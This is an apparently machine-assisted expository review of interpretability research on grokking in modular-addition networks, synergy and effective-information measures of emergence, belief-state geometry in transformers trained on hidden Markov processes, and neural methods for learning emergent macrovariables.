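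Ablations also support this. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increases the loss, the error that training minimises. Removing everything else reduces the loss by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

They used these ablations to define two measures they could track during training. **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, and it falls as the wave circuit forms. **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorisation and rises as the network comes to depend on the waves.

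The two measures divide training into three phases. Memorisation lasted until about epoch 1,400. During circuit formation, which lasted until epoch 9,400, restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, while the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. Clean-up lasted until about epoch 14,000. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, removed the memorised solution, and the test loss suddenly dropped. The jump in performance therefore came after the network had built the circuit responsible for it. Both measures depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so they can only describe grokking after it has happened.

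### Fully connected networks learn waves too

The synergy measurements come from fully connected networks, which have no attention heads and so might not use the same algorithm. Gromov had shown that a two-layer network whose units square their inputs can solve the task with weights made of waves. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) tested whether trained two-layer networks resemble this solution, using a ratio that equals 1 when a neuron's weights contain a single wave component and 1/2 when they are split equally between two. The average was about 1/2, as expected if each neuron uses the sine and cosine of one frequency.

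*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has since reverse-engineered two-layer networks from the start of training to the final model. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that the ability of waves to solve the task does not explain why training finds them, and looks for the reason in the statistics of the training data.

The number of frequencies varies with the training method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) kept only the strongest input frequencies in networks trained with P = 31, where 15 frequencies are possible. Networks trained in the usual way needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to recover 95% of their full test accuracy, while networks trained with an alternative learning rule needed 9.3.

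### Synergy between neurons during grokking

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, wanted a measure of progress that did not require anyone to reverse-engineer the network first. They used O-information, which compares the synergy and redundancy within a group of n variables:

Ω = (n − 2)·H(Z) + Σⱼ [H(Zⱼ) − H(Z without Zⱼ)]

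H(Z) is the entropy of the whole group, and the sum runs over its members. Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. Three copies of one random bit have 1 bit of entropy together, 1 in any pair and 1 each, so Ω = 1 + 3·(1 − 1) = 1. Two independent random bits and their XOR have 2 bits of entropy together, 2 in any pair and 1 each, so Ω = 2 + 3·(1 − 2) = −1. For two variables, Ω is always 0.

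Unlike PID, O-information has no target, so a negative value for a group of neurons describes how their activities depend on one another, whether or not they carry information about the answer. It also measures only the difference between redundancy and synergy, so a group with equal amounts of each scores 0.

Clauw and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 250 neurons on 40% of the pairs for P = 97, using five random seeds for each setting. Calculating Ω for every subset of 250 neurons would be impossible, so they grouped neurons with similar activation patterns into 10 clusters. They then searched every subset of two or more clusters, 1,013 in all. They took the lowest Ω as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy, and called the lowest-scoring subset the synergistic subnetwork. With a low weight decay of 0.1, they saw five phases:

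| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | low | high | – |
| Emergence | rises | falls | test loss peaks |
| Divergence | falls | falls | small peak in test loss |
| Delayed emergence | rises | rises | – |
| Decoupling | falls | rises | test accuracy climbs |

With weight decay of 2, the network went straight from a stronger emergence phase to decoupling. Networks with no weight decay but initial weights eight times larger also had an emergence phase, though their redundancy fell before their synergy rose.

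They also found that settings that led to grokking showed a small peak in synergy early in training, whereas settings with extreme weight decay did not grok and had lower synergy. The peak would be useful as a warning signal, but they tested only a handful of settings and say the idea needs more models and statistical tests. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim that a different signal was a causal precursor of grokking. Memorisation also came before grokking in every run, and on average it came earlier than the signal did, so appearing before grokking is little evidence that a signal causes it.

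Training on scrambled targets would help show whether the peak is related to generalisation. *Invariance before structure* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) used this control on a different kind of network, which learns to predict chaotic time series. Its emergence score compares how well a learned representation predicts its own future with how well the individual units predict it. The score dipped early in training with both real and scrambled targets, but recovered only with real ones. If synergy in a modular addition network also peaked early when the answers were random, the peak would reflect how the network fits its training data.

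### Training the synergistic subnetwork alone

Clauw and colleagues also asked whether the synergistic subnetwork was responsible for generalisation. They extracted it during the emergence phase, set all other neurons to zero and trained it alone. With a weight decay of 2, it grokked in fewer epochs than the full network. With a weight decay of 0.1, where they took the subnetwork from the delayed emergence phase, it performed about as well as the full network.

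The weak point is the comparison with the inverse subnetwork, the neurons that the search did not select. Clauw and colleagues acknowledge that, in the models with an emergence phase, the contrast between the selected and inverse subnetworks was "not that large", and suggest that better clustering might help. Another possible explanation is that many different subsets of neurons are enough to learn the task. Dozens of neurons share each frequency of the wave algorithm in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, and the same may hold here. Clauw and colleagues also describe no comparison with random subsets of the same size. Training a subset alone shows what it can learn, which may differ from what the full network uses it for.

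### What the synergy estimate can miss

Another difficulty is that Clauw and colleagues estimate entropy by rescaling each variable to a Gaussian distribution and then using the Gaussian entropy formula, which depends only on the correlations between pairs of variables. The two bits and their XOR are uncorrelated in every pair, so this method would give them an Ω of 0.

Multiplying two waves creates the same kind of dependence. Over all pairs of inputs, cos(wₖa)·cos(wₖb) is uncorrelated with cos(wₖa) and with cos(wₖb), although the two together determine it. The estimate therefore cannot detect the synergy in this multiplication, on which the whole algorithm depends. It can detect the synergy of a sum, because a weighted sum of a sine and a cosine correlates with both of them. The sine and cosine do not correlate with each other, and the three waves together have a strongly negative Ω. Some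 of the measured synergy could therefore come from neurons that carry the same frequency at different phases (starting angles).

### Do the phases line up?

In both accounts of training, the network builds something before test accuracy improves, then simplifies as accuracy rises. Emergence might correspond to circuit formation, and decoupling to clean-up. Redundancy might well rise during clean-up, as the remaining neurons converge on a few frequencies.

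The resemblance is suggestive at best, because the architectures, moduli and training settings differ, and nobody appears to have computed both sets of measures on the same run. The low-weight-decay network also has a divergence phase, in which synergy falls again before generalisation, and this has no obvious counterpart in Nanda and colleagues' phases. Calculating restricted and excluded loss at each checkpoint of Clauw and colleagues' networks would show whether synergy rises when the wave circuit forms.

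### Do the clusters match the frequency groups?

Clauw and colleagues did not check whether their clusters correspond to groups of neurons with the same frequency, and no later work seems to have done so. Two features of their method make a close match unlikely.

The clustering depends on phase as well as frequency because it measures the distance between neurons' activation patterns. Two equally strong waves of the same frequency are as far apart as two waves of different frequencies when their phases differ by a quarter-turn, and even farther apart when they differ by a half-turn. The method will therefore tend to split neurons of the same frequency among several clusters, and if the network uses five or more frequencies, ten clusters may be too few to keep the frequencies separate.

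Synergy also adds up across frequencies. The O-information of two independent groups taken together is the sum of their separate values, and the Gaussian method treats waves of different frequencies as independent because they are uncorrelated. The most synergistic subset would therefore tend to combine clusters from several frequency groups, even if every cluster contained only one frequency. Testing whether that subset is a single frequency group would almost guarantee a negative answer.

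A better test would first compare the clusters with the frequency groups and then compare the effects of removing them:

1. Train the networks as Clauw and colleagues did, and confirm that removing the strongest frequencies destroys performance.
2. Calculate how much of each frequency is present in every neuron's incoming weights, and label the neuron with its dominant frequency. Set aside neurons with no clear winner.
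3. Repeat the clustering and calculate the mutual information between a neuron's cluster and its frequency label.
4. Shuffle the labels among the neurons many times and recalculate. With 250 neurons, ten clusters and five equal frequency groups, perfect agreement would give 2.32 bits, while shuffled labels would give about 0.1.
5. In the trained network, without retraining, ablate the synergistic clusters, the remaining clusters, each frequency group and random sets of neurons of the same sizes.

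*Grokking Can Be Steered* already includes controls like those in the last step, but for frequencies rather than clusters. It compares keeping or removing the strongest frequencies with keeping or removing randomly drawn ones, using 20 random draws per network. The whole test would take little compute because Clauw and colleagues' networks are small.

### Other measures that change during grokking

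The closest thing to a direct comparison uses spectral entropy, a measure of compression. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tracked the spectral entropy of a one-layer transformer's last hidden representation. Spectral entropy is 1 when activity varies equally in all directions and 0 when it varies along only one. In all ten runs it fell below about 0.61 before the network generalised, on average 1,020 steps earlier.

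In five runs, the researchers also measured how closely the ten main directions of activity matched waves in a + b. As entropy fell, this alignment rose from about 0.12 to 0.62, and the correlation between entropy and alignment averaged −0.82. Two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate even if they are unrelated, but the researchers also intervened by mixing representations between inputs, which kept the entropy from collapsing. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps, or about 8,300 when they held the size of the weights to its normal course. They note that the mixing may have affected training in other ways.

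But low entropy does not always indicate waves. In a fully connected network trained with P = 41, entropy fell further, from 0.76 to 0.15, yet the network did not generalise within 80,000 steps. Its activity had concentrated on a few directions that had almost no alignment with waves. Truong and colleagues attribute the failure to the architecture. Since Clauw and colleagues' fully connected networks did grok, the training settings seem a likelier cause.

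*Grokking* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the complexity of a 48-layer transformer's weights by rounding each weight to one of four levels and counting how many simple patterns appear in small blocks of the rounded weights. Complexity fell sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, while the embedding concentrated its strength in a few frequencies. Compression and wave features appeared together, as in the spectral entropy work, but the complexity score does not identify the frequencies or the neurons that carry them.

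Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025) also applied O-information (Ω) outside modular addition, in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*. They calculated it for the three class scores of an image classifier. On pictures of clothing, Ω jumped from negative to positive as the classifier began to generalise. On satellite images, where the classifier overfitted, Ω stayed negative. The classifier generalised only partially on clothing, recognising fewer than 10% of the bags it was tested on. Because Ω was calculated from the classifier's outputs, it cannot locate anything inside the network. The shift from synergy to redundancy on clothing resembles Clauw and colleagues' decoupling phase, whereas Riedl and Rosas suggest that systems tend to move from redundancy to synergy as they become more capable.

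Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, argue that progress measures work because they indirectly track how evenly the network spaces its embeddings, which weight decay encourages. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) likens the later phase of training to coarse-graining. If either is right, synergy could follow the course of grokking without causing it, because both have a common cause.

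### Do wave features have higher effective information?

Truong (2026), in *Emergence via Phase Transitions*, claims that the wave features of a grokked network have higher EI than the token embeddings the network starts from. This is a theoretical result. Across 111 training runs, Truong measured final accuracy, the size of the weights, the shape of the accuracy curves and the timing of grokking, but not EI.

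The proof depends on treating early training as a random choice between a mechanism that memorises and one that generalises. It counts this randomness as noise, which the final mechanism eliminates. But at any training step, a network's weights define a single deterministic function. The theorem also requires the final mechanism to produce sufficiently varied outputs, a condition that Truong conjectures holds for neural networks.

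When a network has learned modular addition and its inputs a and b are uniformly random, all 113 answers are equally likely. The inputs determine the answer, so EI is log₂ 113, or 6.82 bits, the maximum for 113 answers. The cosine and sine of wₖ(a + b) at any one frequency identify a + b mod P exactly, because 113 is prime, so these wave features have the same EI about the answer as the token embeddings. Normalised EI, however, is higher for the sum, as it was for y in the equality network.

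### The verdict for modular addition

The variables found by EI and by interpretability match exactly, but the match is uninformative. The coarsest grouping of inputs with maximal EI is a + b mod P, and this sum and the wave pair at each frequency determine each other. EI therefore identifies the answer, as it did for the equality network, but doesn't distinguish the five frequencies this network uses from the 51 it could have used instead. O-information yields a subset of clusters and a score, so there is no variable to compare.

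In components, nobody has tested the match. The correlation between spectral entropy and wave alignment concerns a whole layer and does not select neurons.

The evidence so far is weak. Removing a key frequency from the transformer's output badly damages its performance. Clauw and colleagues found no comparably clear difference between the synergistic subnetwork and the neurons left out of it. They also retrained the neurons they kept, so their result does not show what the original network would lose without those neurons.

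## Transformers trained on hidden Markov processes

Researchers had to take apart a modular addition network to learn which variables it used. For some prediction tasks, a theory from computational mechanics specifies before training which variable a network should use, including its value on every input. Computational mechanics is a branch of complex-systems science that studies what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future. Researchers have tested the theory on small transformers trained to predict the next token of artificial sequences.

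### Belief states and causal states

A hidden Markov process moves at random among a set of hidden states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state, and emits a token at each step. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process called Zero-One-Random, which repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit forever. Its hidden states are the three positions in this cycle. S₀ emits a 0 and moves to S₁, S₁ emits a 1 and moves to Sᵣ, and Sᵣ emits either bit with equal probability and moves back to S₀.

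The belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Bayes' rule updates it after every token x:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities. Entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The denominator is the total probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

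Suppose an observer starts with a belief of 1/3 in each state and sees a 1. S₀ cannot have emitted it. S₁ always emits a 1 and moves to Sᵣ, which contributes 1/3 to Sᵣ. Sᵣ emits a 1 half the time and moves to S₀, which contributes 1/6 to S₀. The contributions add up to 1/2, and dividing by that total gives a new belief of 1/3 in S₀ and 2/3 in Sᵣ. If the next token is a 0, S₀ contributes 1/3 to S₁, and Sᵣ contributes half of its 2/3 to S₀. After rescaling, the belief is 1/2 in S₀ and 1/2 in S₁. After a third token, whether 0 or 1, the observer knows which state the process is in.

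| Tokens seen | S₀ | S₁ | Sᵣ | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Three of these beliefs give the same odds for the next token but different odds for the one after it. A predictor that kept only the next-token odds would therefore do worse one step later.

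Computational mechanics also defines a variable without reference to hidden states. It groups pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future into classes called causal states. Zero-One-Random has three, one for each place in the cycle. An observer who has seen only a token or two passes through other belief states before reaching one of these. The causal states are the coarsest grouping of pasts that keeps all the information the past contains about the future. The criterion is therefore sufficiency for prediction, and it involves no interventions or search for a highest score.

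### When a macrovariable runs on its own

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, build an account of emergence on causal states. Their model is a computer program. When a computer executes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on the details of the transistors that store them. They ask when a macrovariable of a natural system has the same independence, and they define three conditions:

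- **Informational closure**: the macrovariable's own past predicts its future as well as the complete micro-level past does.
- **Causal closure**: every micro-level difference that matters to the macrovariable's future shows up in the macrovariable's own past. Formally, one groups the micro-level pasts that predict the same macro-level future, does the same with the macro-level pasts, and checks that the two sets of groups correspond one to one.
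- **Computational closure**: the causal states of the macrovariable are a coarse-graining of the causal states of the detailed system, so merging states in the detailed machine gives the simpler machine directly.

Informational and causal closure are provably equivalent. If the macrovariable depends only on the system's present micro-level state, each also implies computational closure. Computational closure does not imply the other two, because a macrovariable's causal states can be a coarse-graining of the micro-level causal states even when the macrovariable leaves out a distinction that affects its own future.

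A standard model of gas in two connected chambers illustrates closure. At each step, the model picks one of n particles at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. With 40 particles, 30 of them on the left, and q = 0.5, the number on the left falls to 29 with probability 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.375 and rises to 31 with probability 0.125, regardless of which particles are on the left. One can therefore simulate the number exactly without tracking individual particles, and setting the number gives as much control over its future as controlling the particles would.

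Rosas and colleagues find the same property in a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory whose neurons settle into stored patterns. Each neuron's input depends only on how much the current activity overlaps with each pattern, so the overlaps predict their own future as well as all the neurons together could.

The guarantee about control holds only if the detailed description is complete. Otherwise, closure concerns only prediction. Unlike maximising EI, closure does not pick out a single level. The full system and a constant are always closed, and there can be several closed levels in between. A stream of pure noise inside the system is also closed, but Rosas and colleagues filter it out by comparing causal states, since noise has the same one-state machine as a constant.

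Belief states satisfy the condition. The current belief gives the probabilities of the next token, and the next belief depends only on the current belief and that token, so an observer can discard the earlier tokens. But this is a fact about the process that generates the data, and a transformer could predict the data well without storing beliefs in any recognisable form.

### Finding the beliefs in the residual stream

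Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer stores these beliefs, using a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) uses a version that stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and emits that state's most likely token with probability 0.85. The tokens are noisy enough that an observer never becomes certain of the hidden state. A belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The points for all possible pasts form a fractal.

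Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3, recorded the residual stream for every possible input, and labelled each activation with the ideal belief for that input. They then used linear regression to fit a map b ≈ Wa + c from activations a to beliefs b. A two-dimensional plane within the 64 dimensions of the final layer reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

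Shai and colleagues checked whether the regression itself had produced the fractal, since a flexible enough fit can produce any shape. When they shuffled the labels, which kept the target fractal but broke its link with the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. Fitting the map on 20% of the data and testing it on the rest gave a similar error to fitting it on all the data.

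The Mess3 result could also arise if the network represented only next-token odds, because beliefs that lie close together in Mess3 give similar odds. The Random-Random-XOR process, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then their XOR, separates the two explanations because many of its 36 belief states have identical next-token odds. Distances between the network's representations tracked distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token odds poorly (R² = 0.31). However, the regression recovered these beliefs only from the activations of all the layers together, not from any single layer. Using all the layers gave the regression more dimensions to fit with, and Shai and colleagues describe the shuffling control only for Mess3.

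Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly, so linear storage is not inevitable either.

### What an untrained network already contains

Shai and colleagues repeated the Mess3 regression at several points in training and saw the fractal sharpen gradually, which they took as evidence that it did not come from the architecture or the initial weights. However, in one set-up in *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), with two interacting processes and sequences of eight tokens, the regression already explained at least 83% of the variance in the beliefs before training. It explained almost none of the variance in shuffled beliefs, so it was not simply overfitting.

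This is probably because an untrained transformer already mixes earlier tokens into each position, and over eight tokens a roughly weighted tally of those tokens approximates the belief fairly well. Training cut the unexplained share of variance from as much as 17% to 0.2% or less. A high R² from a linear probe is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned to track beliefs. The improvement during training is much better evidence.

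Farrugia-Roberts tracked the improvement in 16 transformers over 10 million training steps, ten times as many steps as Shai and colleagues used. The linear map's error and the prediction loss both fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. In one transformer trained for 100 million steps, the map's error later rose again and seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer cannot express the exact beliefs and settles on a nearby approximation, but a simple model of this idea did not fit the measurements quantitatively.

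### How attention builds a belief

The approximation is itself structured. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found two fractals in the activations of one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. The final activations matched the beliefs, but the activations between the attention layer and the neurons formed a different fractal.

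The attention layer produces that pattern by adding vectors. Each token contributes one of three vectors, which point towards the corners of a triangle, and its weight depends almost entirely on how far back the token is. If the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, the weight is multiplied by 1 − 3x for each step back. For x = 0.15 this factor is 0.55, so a token three places back counts about a sixth as much as the current one. Piotrowski and colleagues derived this from an equation that starts from the average belief and adds a correction for each token, calculated as if that token were the only one seen.

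Adding separate corrections doesn't give the same result as Bayes' rule. In the Zero-One-Random process, for example, the corrections after a 1 and then a 0 add up to "probabilities" of 2/3 for S₀, 2/3 for S₁ and −1/3 for Sᵣ, but the correct values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. In the Mess3 transformers, the neurons after the attention layer turn the sum into something close to the correct belief.

In a one-layer transformer, attention reads the tokens' embeddings before the network has computed any beliefs, so the network works out each belief afresh from the tokens instead of using the belief at the previous position. The belief state is like software in that an observer could run it on its own, but this network doesn't run it that way. A deeper transformer could, because its later layers can read beliefs that earlier layers computed at previous positions.

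### Several beliefs at once

The theory specifies what an optimal predictor must distinguish, but not how a network lays that information out. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes in parallel and merged their outputs into a single token with 432 possible values, so nothing in the data marked the separate processes. Each process has a three-dimensional state. A joint belief over all five needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need 5 × 2 = 10.

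Training reduced the number of dimensions needed to cover 95% of the variance in the final activations from about 100 to 11. The five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Results were similar in a transformer with a 480-dimensional residual stream, which had more than enough dimensions to represent the five beliefs jointly.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which correlates the beliefs about the five processes, so storing them separately loses information. The networks still went to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They expanded to recover the lost information only later, and mainly when the noise was strong. Early in training, then, these networks represented the beliefs as separate variables instead of using the sufficient representation that the theory specifies.

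Ehrlich and colleagues extended the work to processes that influence each other, and proved that any sequence of paired tokens can be treated as the output of two agents in a feedback loop. As in the equality network, the same behaviour may have several valid factorisations, and Ehrlich and colleagues leave open which one a transformer will learn.

They also found that a coarser description can take more dimensions to predict. An ideal predictor needed 8 dimensions when both agents' tokens were visible and about 22 when one agent's tokens were hidden. In the trained transformers, hiding an agent raised the average from 16 dimensions to 27 or 28, with an increase in all ten comparisons. These counts are the number of dimensions needed to cover 95% of the variance, and the effect disappeared when the threshold was 80%. In the terms of Rosas and colleagues, the visible tokens are not a closed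 level, because the hidden tokens would help to predict them.

### Do sparse autoencoders recover the beliefs?

All of these experiments rely on knowing the process that generated the data. That process is unknown for a language model, so finding its beliefs requires a method that works without labels. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) tried SAEs on a small transformer trained on five parallel processes like those above. The paper grouped dictionary entries whose directions lay close to a common subspace, then fitted a triangle or similar shape to each group's activity.

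The entries fell into five groups, one for each process. The groups predicted the true beliefs with an R² between 0.31 and 0.89, averaging 0.61. Each entry fired in one region of a triangle and did not correspond to a belief or a hidden state, so only the whole group described the variable. Treating each entry as one of the network's variables would have produced many features instead of the theory's five beliefs.

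Levinson then searched layer 20 of Google's language model Gemma-2-9B and selected 13 candidate groups. The main test was whether a token's position in the fitted shape predicted next-token probabilities better than the best single entry. Five of the 13 passed, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. This test is fairly weak, because a position has at least two coordinates and may predict better than one entry without representing a belief.

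The interventions were even less convincing. Pushing activations towards a corner of the shape scored 0.419 for changing the text as intended in the best group, but 0.358 in one random group. The best group also lost its predictive advantage in the interior of its shape, where a mixture of states should matter most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and notes that there is no labelled data on the hidden states of ordinary text to check it against.

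### Does the network use its beliefs?

A linear probe can show that a variable is decodable from the activations, but not that the rest of the network uses it. Shai and colleagues acknowledged this in their 2024 paper, which did not test whether the transformer performs Bayesian updates. Ehrlich and colleagues ran a more direct test, similar to an interchange intervention. They took a belief about one agent from a different sequence and wrote it into the activations, leaving the belief about the other agent unchanged, then compared the network's next-token probabilities with those of an ideal observer whose beliefs had changed in the same way.

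The edit closed about 98% of the gap between having no effect and matching the ideal observer. Writing in a blend of the old and new beliefs produced correspondingly intermediate predictions, which a lookup table of familiar cases would not explain. The edits worked less well in two set-ups containing a different process. They closed between 69% and 90% of the gap in three cases, and in the fourth they left the output 41% further from the target than no edit did. Ehrlich and colleagues do not know why.

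Their method also shows why probes alone can mislead. Editing along the directions a probe had found often failed, apparently because a probe can pick up faint directions that correlate with the belief but have little effect on the output. To find the directions that do affect the output, they had to fit a map from beliefs to activations instead.

The edit came after the last layer, though, so it could affect only a normalisation step and the output layer. It shows that the output layer reads the beliefs from these directions, but not whether earlier layers use one belief to compute another. Testing that would require making the same edit in the middle of a deeper network and then checking the beliefs at later positions.

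### What EI and synergy would select

None of these studies calculated EI or synergy for the belief states, but Zero-One-Random is small enough to illustrate how EI would behave. Six three-token contexts are possible. The next token is 0 after 010 or 011, 1 after 100 or 110, and random after 001 or 101. The causal states group the contexts into these three pairs.

| Grouping of the six contexts | EI about the next token | EI about the next context or group | The latter, normalised |
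|---|---|---|---|
| None (six contexts) | 0.67 | 2.25 | 0.87 |
| Only 001 and 101 merged (five groups) | 0.80 | 1.92 | 0.83 |
| The three causal states | 0.67 | 1.58 | 1.00 |

*EI in bits.*

With the next token as the effect, EI is higher for the five-group version than for the causal states. The five-group version keeps 010 and 011 apart although they have identical futures, because merging them would give the random group a larger share of the interventions. With the next context as the effect, raw EI is highest at full detail, while normalised EI, which equals the score in Hoel's successor theory, is highest for the causal states. That last result depends on the regular cycle, which makes the three causal states follow one another with certainty and which Mess3 lacks.

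Synergy is no better at identifying the variable. In Random-Random-XOR, all the information that the two random bits give about the third token is synergistic. PID would measure only the amount of this synergy, and the correlation-based estimate that Clauw and colleagues used would not detect it at all.

The five parallel processes cause the opposite error. Each belief carries information only about its own part of the combined token, so the smaller-of-the-two rule would produce spurious synergy between any two beliefs, as it did for the copy gate.

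### The verdict for belief states

The variables found by interpretability and by the theory of prediction match more closely here than in the earlier cases. In small trained transformers, the linear maps recover the belief state almost exactly, and the belief state is a closed macrovariable in the sense of Rosas and colleagues. However, EI selects the corresponding causal states only with a suitable target and normalisation, and PID does not return a variable.

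The regressions find directions across the whole residual stream, and no study has compared the synergy of individual heads or neurons with their role in computing the beliefs.

Editing a belief usually changes the next-token predictions as the theory requires, at least at the final layer. No one has tested EI or synergy by intervening on a grouping that either measure selected in these networks.

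## Variables learned by maximising an emergence measure

The earlier cases concerned how an emergence measure would treat variables that someone had already identified, such as w and x or a belief state. Another approach is to train a neural network on raw measurements of a system to find the variable that scores highest. If this recovers the right variable in simulated systems, the obvious next step is to try it on a trained network's activations. Of the two main methods, one is based on EI and the other on synergy.

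### The Neural Information Squeezer

Zhang and Liu (2022), in *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence*, introduced the EI method. It starts from a series of detailed states, each a list of p numbers, and has four steps:

1. An invertible network turns the state xₜ into another list of p numbers. Since one can run the network backwards, this step loses no information.
2. The method keeps the first q numbers, which form the macrostate yₜ, and discards the rest.
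3. A second network learns the macro dynamics by predicting yₜ₊₁ from yₜ.
4. The method fills the discarded places with random numbers and runs the invertible network backwards, which gives a prediction of the next detailed state.

Training reduces the error of this last prediction. Zhang and Liu repeat the process for each q and keep the q whose macro dynamics have the highest EI.

The states are continuous, so the method uses an adapted form of effective information (EI). It spreads interventions evenly over a box from −L to L in each dimension and treats the next state as the network's prediction plus Gaussian noise. The resulting EI grows with the number of dimensions, so the method divides it by that number. The degree of causal emergence is the macro dynamics' EI per dimension minus that of the detailed dynamics, and L cancels out of the difference.

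In this version, EI helps to choose q but has no influence on which variable the network learns for a given q. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, brought EI into the training itself, in a successor called NIS+. EI equals the entropy of the interventions minus the uncertainty that remains about yₜ once yₜ₊₁ is known. The first quantity is fixed, so one can raise EI by making the past easier to infer from the future. NIS+ therefore trains another network, g, to guess yₜ from yₜ₊₁, and minimises

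Σₜ w(xₜ)·‖yₜ − g(yₜ₊₁)‖ + λ·‖x̂ₜ₊₁ − xₜ₊₁‖

The weight w is larger for macrostates that are rare in the data, which imitates setting every macrostate equally often. The second term is the error in predicting the next detailed state, and λ sets its importance. Yang and colleagues also offer this accuracy requirement as an answer to Eberhardt and Lee's objection that maximising EI can distort the causal facts.

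### Why a constant can score well

Unless the learned variable must also predict the detailed state, the continuous search has a trivial solution, which is to give every detailed state the value 1. In the discrete theory this leaves a single macrostate, with an EI of 0. But in the continuous version, the second network is trained on a number that never changes, so it can learn the rule yₜ₊₁ = yₜ without error. The EI calculation then sets y to values across the whole box, and the rule preserves each of them. EI is therefore very large, although the system never takes any value but 1. The requirement rules this out because the detailed state can't be reconstructed from a constant and random numbers.

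This requirement doesn't prevent a milder version of the problem. Dividing y by 10 also divides its noise by 10, but the interventions still cover the same box, so EI rises by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats (3.3 bits), per dimension. The decoder can multiply y by 10 again, so its predictions are as good as before. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* (Liu, Yuan and Zhang, 2024) prevents this by limiting how much entropy per dimension the coarse-graining may remove. Raising this limit, η, by one unit adds one unit to the maximum causal emergence, so the result depends partly on a number the researcher chose. The first term of the NIS+ loss also falls when y shrinks, so the EI values from NIS+ may depend partly on scale.

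### Learning a variable from Ψ

The synergy method uses a quantity called Ψ, which is the third emergence test that Riedl and Rosas describe. For a system with parts X¹ to Xⁿ and a macrovariable V computed from them,

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σᵢ I(Xⁱₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

The first term is the information that V carries about its own future. The sum adds up the information that each part alone carries about V's future. If Ψ is positive, the first term is larger than the sum, which is enough to establish emergence in this theory.

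A negative Ψ is inconclusive because Ψ subtracts redundant information more than once. Suppose three neurons all hold the same bit, which never changes, and V is that bit. V and each of the neurons carry 1 bit about V's future, so Ψ is 1 − 3 = −2. An adjusted version adds back n − 1 times the least information that any one part carries about V's future, where n is the number of parts, which gives 0 here.

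*Learning diverse causally emergent representations from time series data* (McSharry, Kaplanis and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to compute V from the parts so that Ψ is as high as possible. Other networks, called critics, estimate the mutual information terms in Ψ. The first network could raise the estimated Ψ by exploiting the critics' mistakes, so the researchers update the critics more often than they update that network. After training, they freeze V, retrain the critics and accept V only if the adjusted Ψ is positive.

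A constant V has a Ψ of 0 because it carries no information. This is harmless if some other variable scores above 0. But if the parts are so redundant that every other variable scores below 0, the constant has the highest Ψ, and only the check after training would reject it.

### What the searches recovered

| System | Known answer | Source | What the method learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring with two noisy sensors | Position and velocity | Zhang and Liu | Both, with emergence highest at the true q = 2 |
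| Chain of eight states | Seven states grouped, one apart | Zhang and Liu | The same grouping |
| Simulated epidemic | Shares of people susceptible and infected | Yang and colleagues | Both, in different coordinates |
| Flock of 16 birds | Two groups that turn differently | Yang and colleagues | Eight variables, four for each group |
| Strings of six bits | Parity of the first five bits | McSharry and colleagues | The parity |
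| Glider in the Game of Life | Its shape and position | McSharry and colleagues | Some of the shape, none of the position |

The eight-state chain is Hoel's example from the introduction. Its known answer was chosen by maximising EI, so this result tests the search but not the measure.

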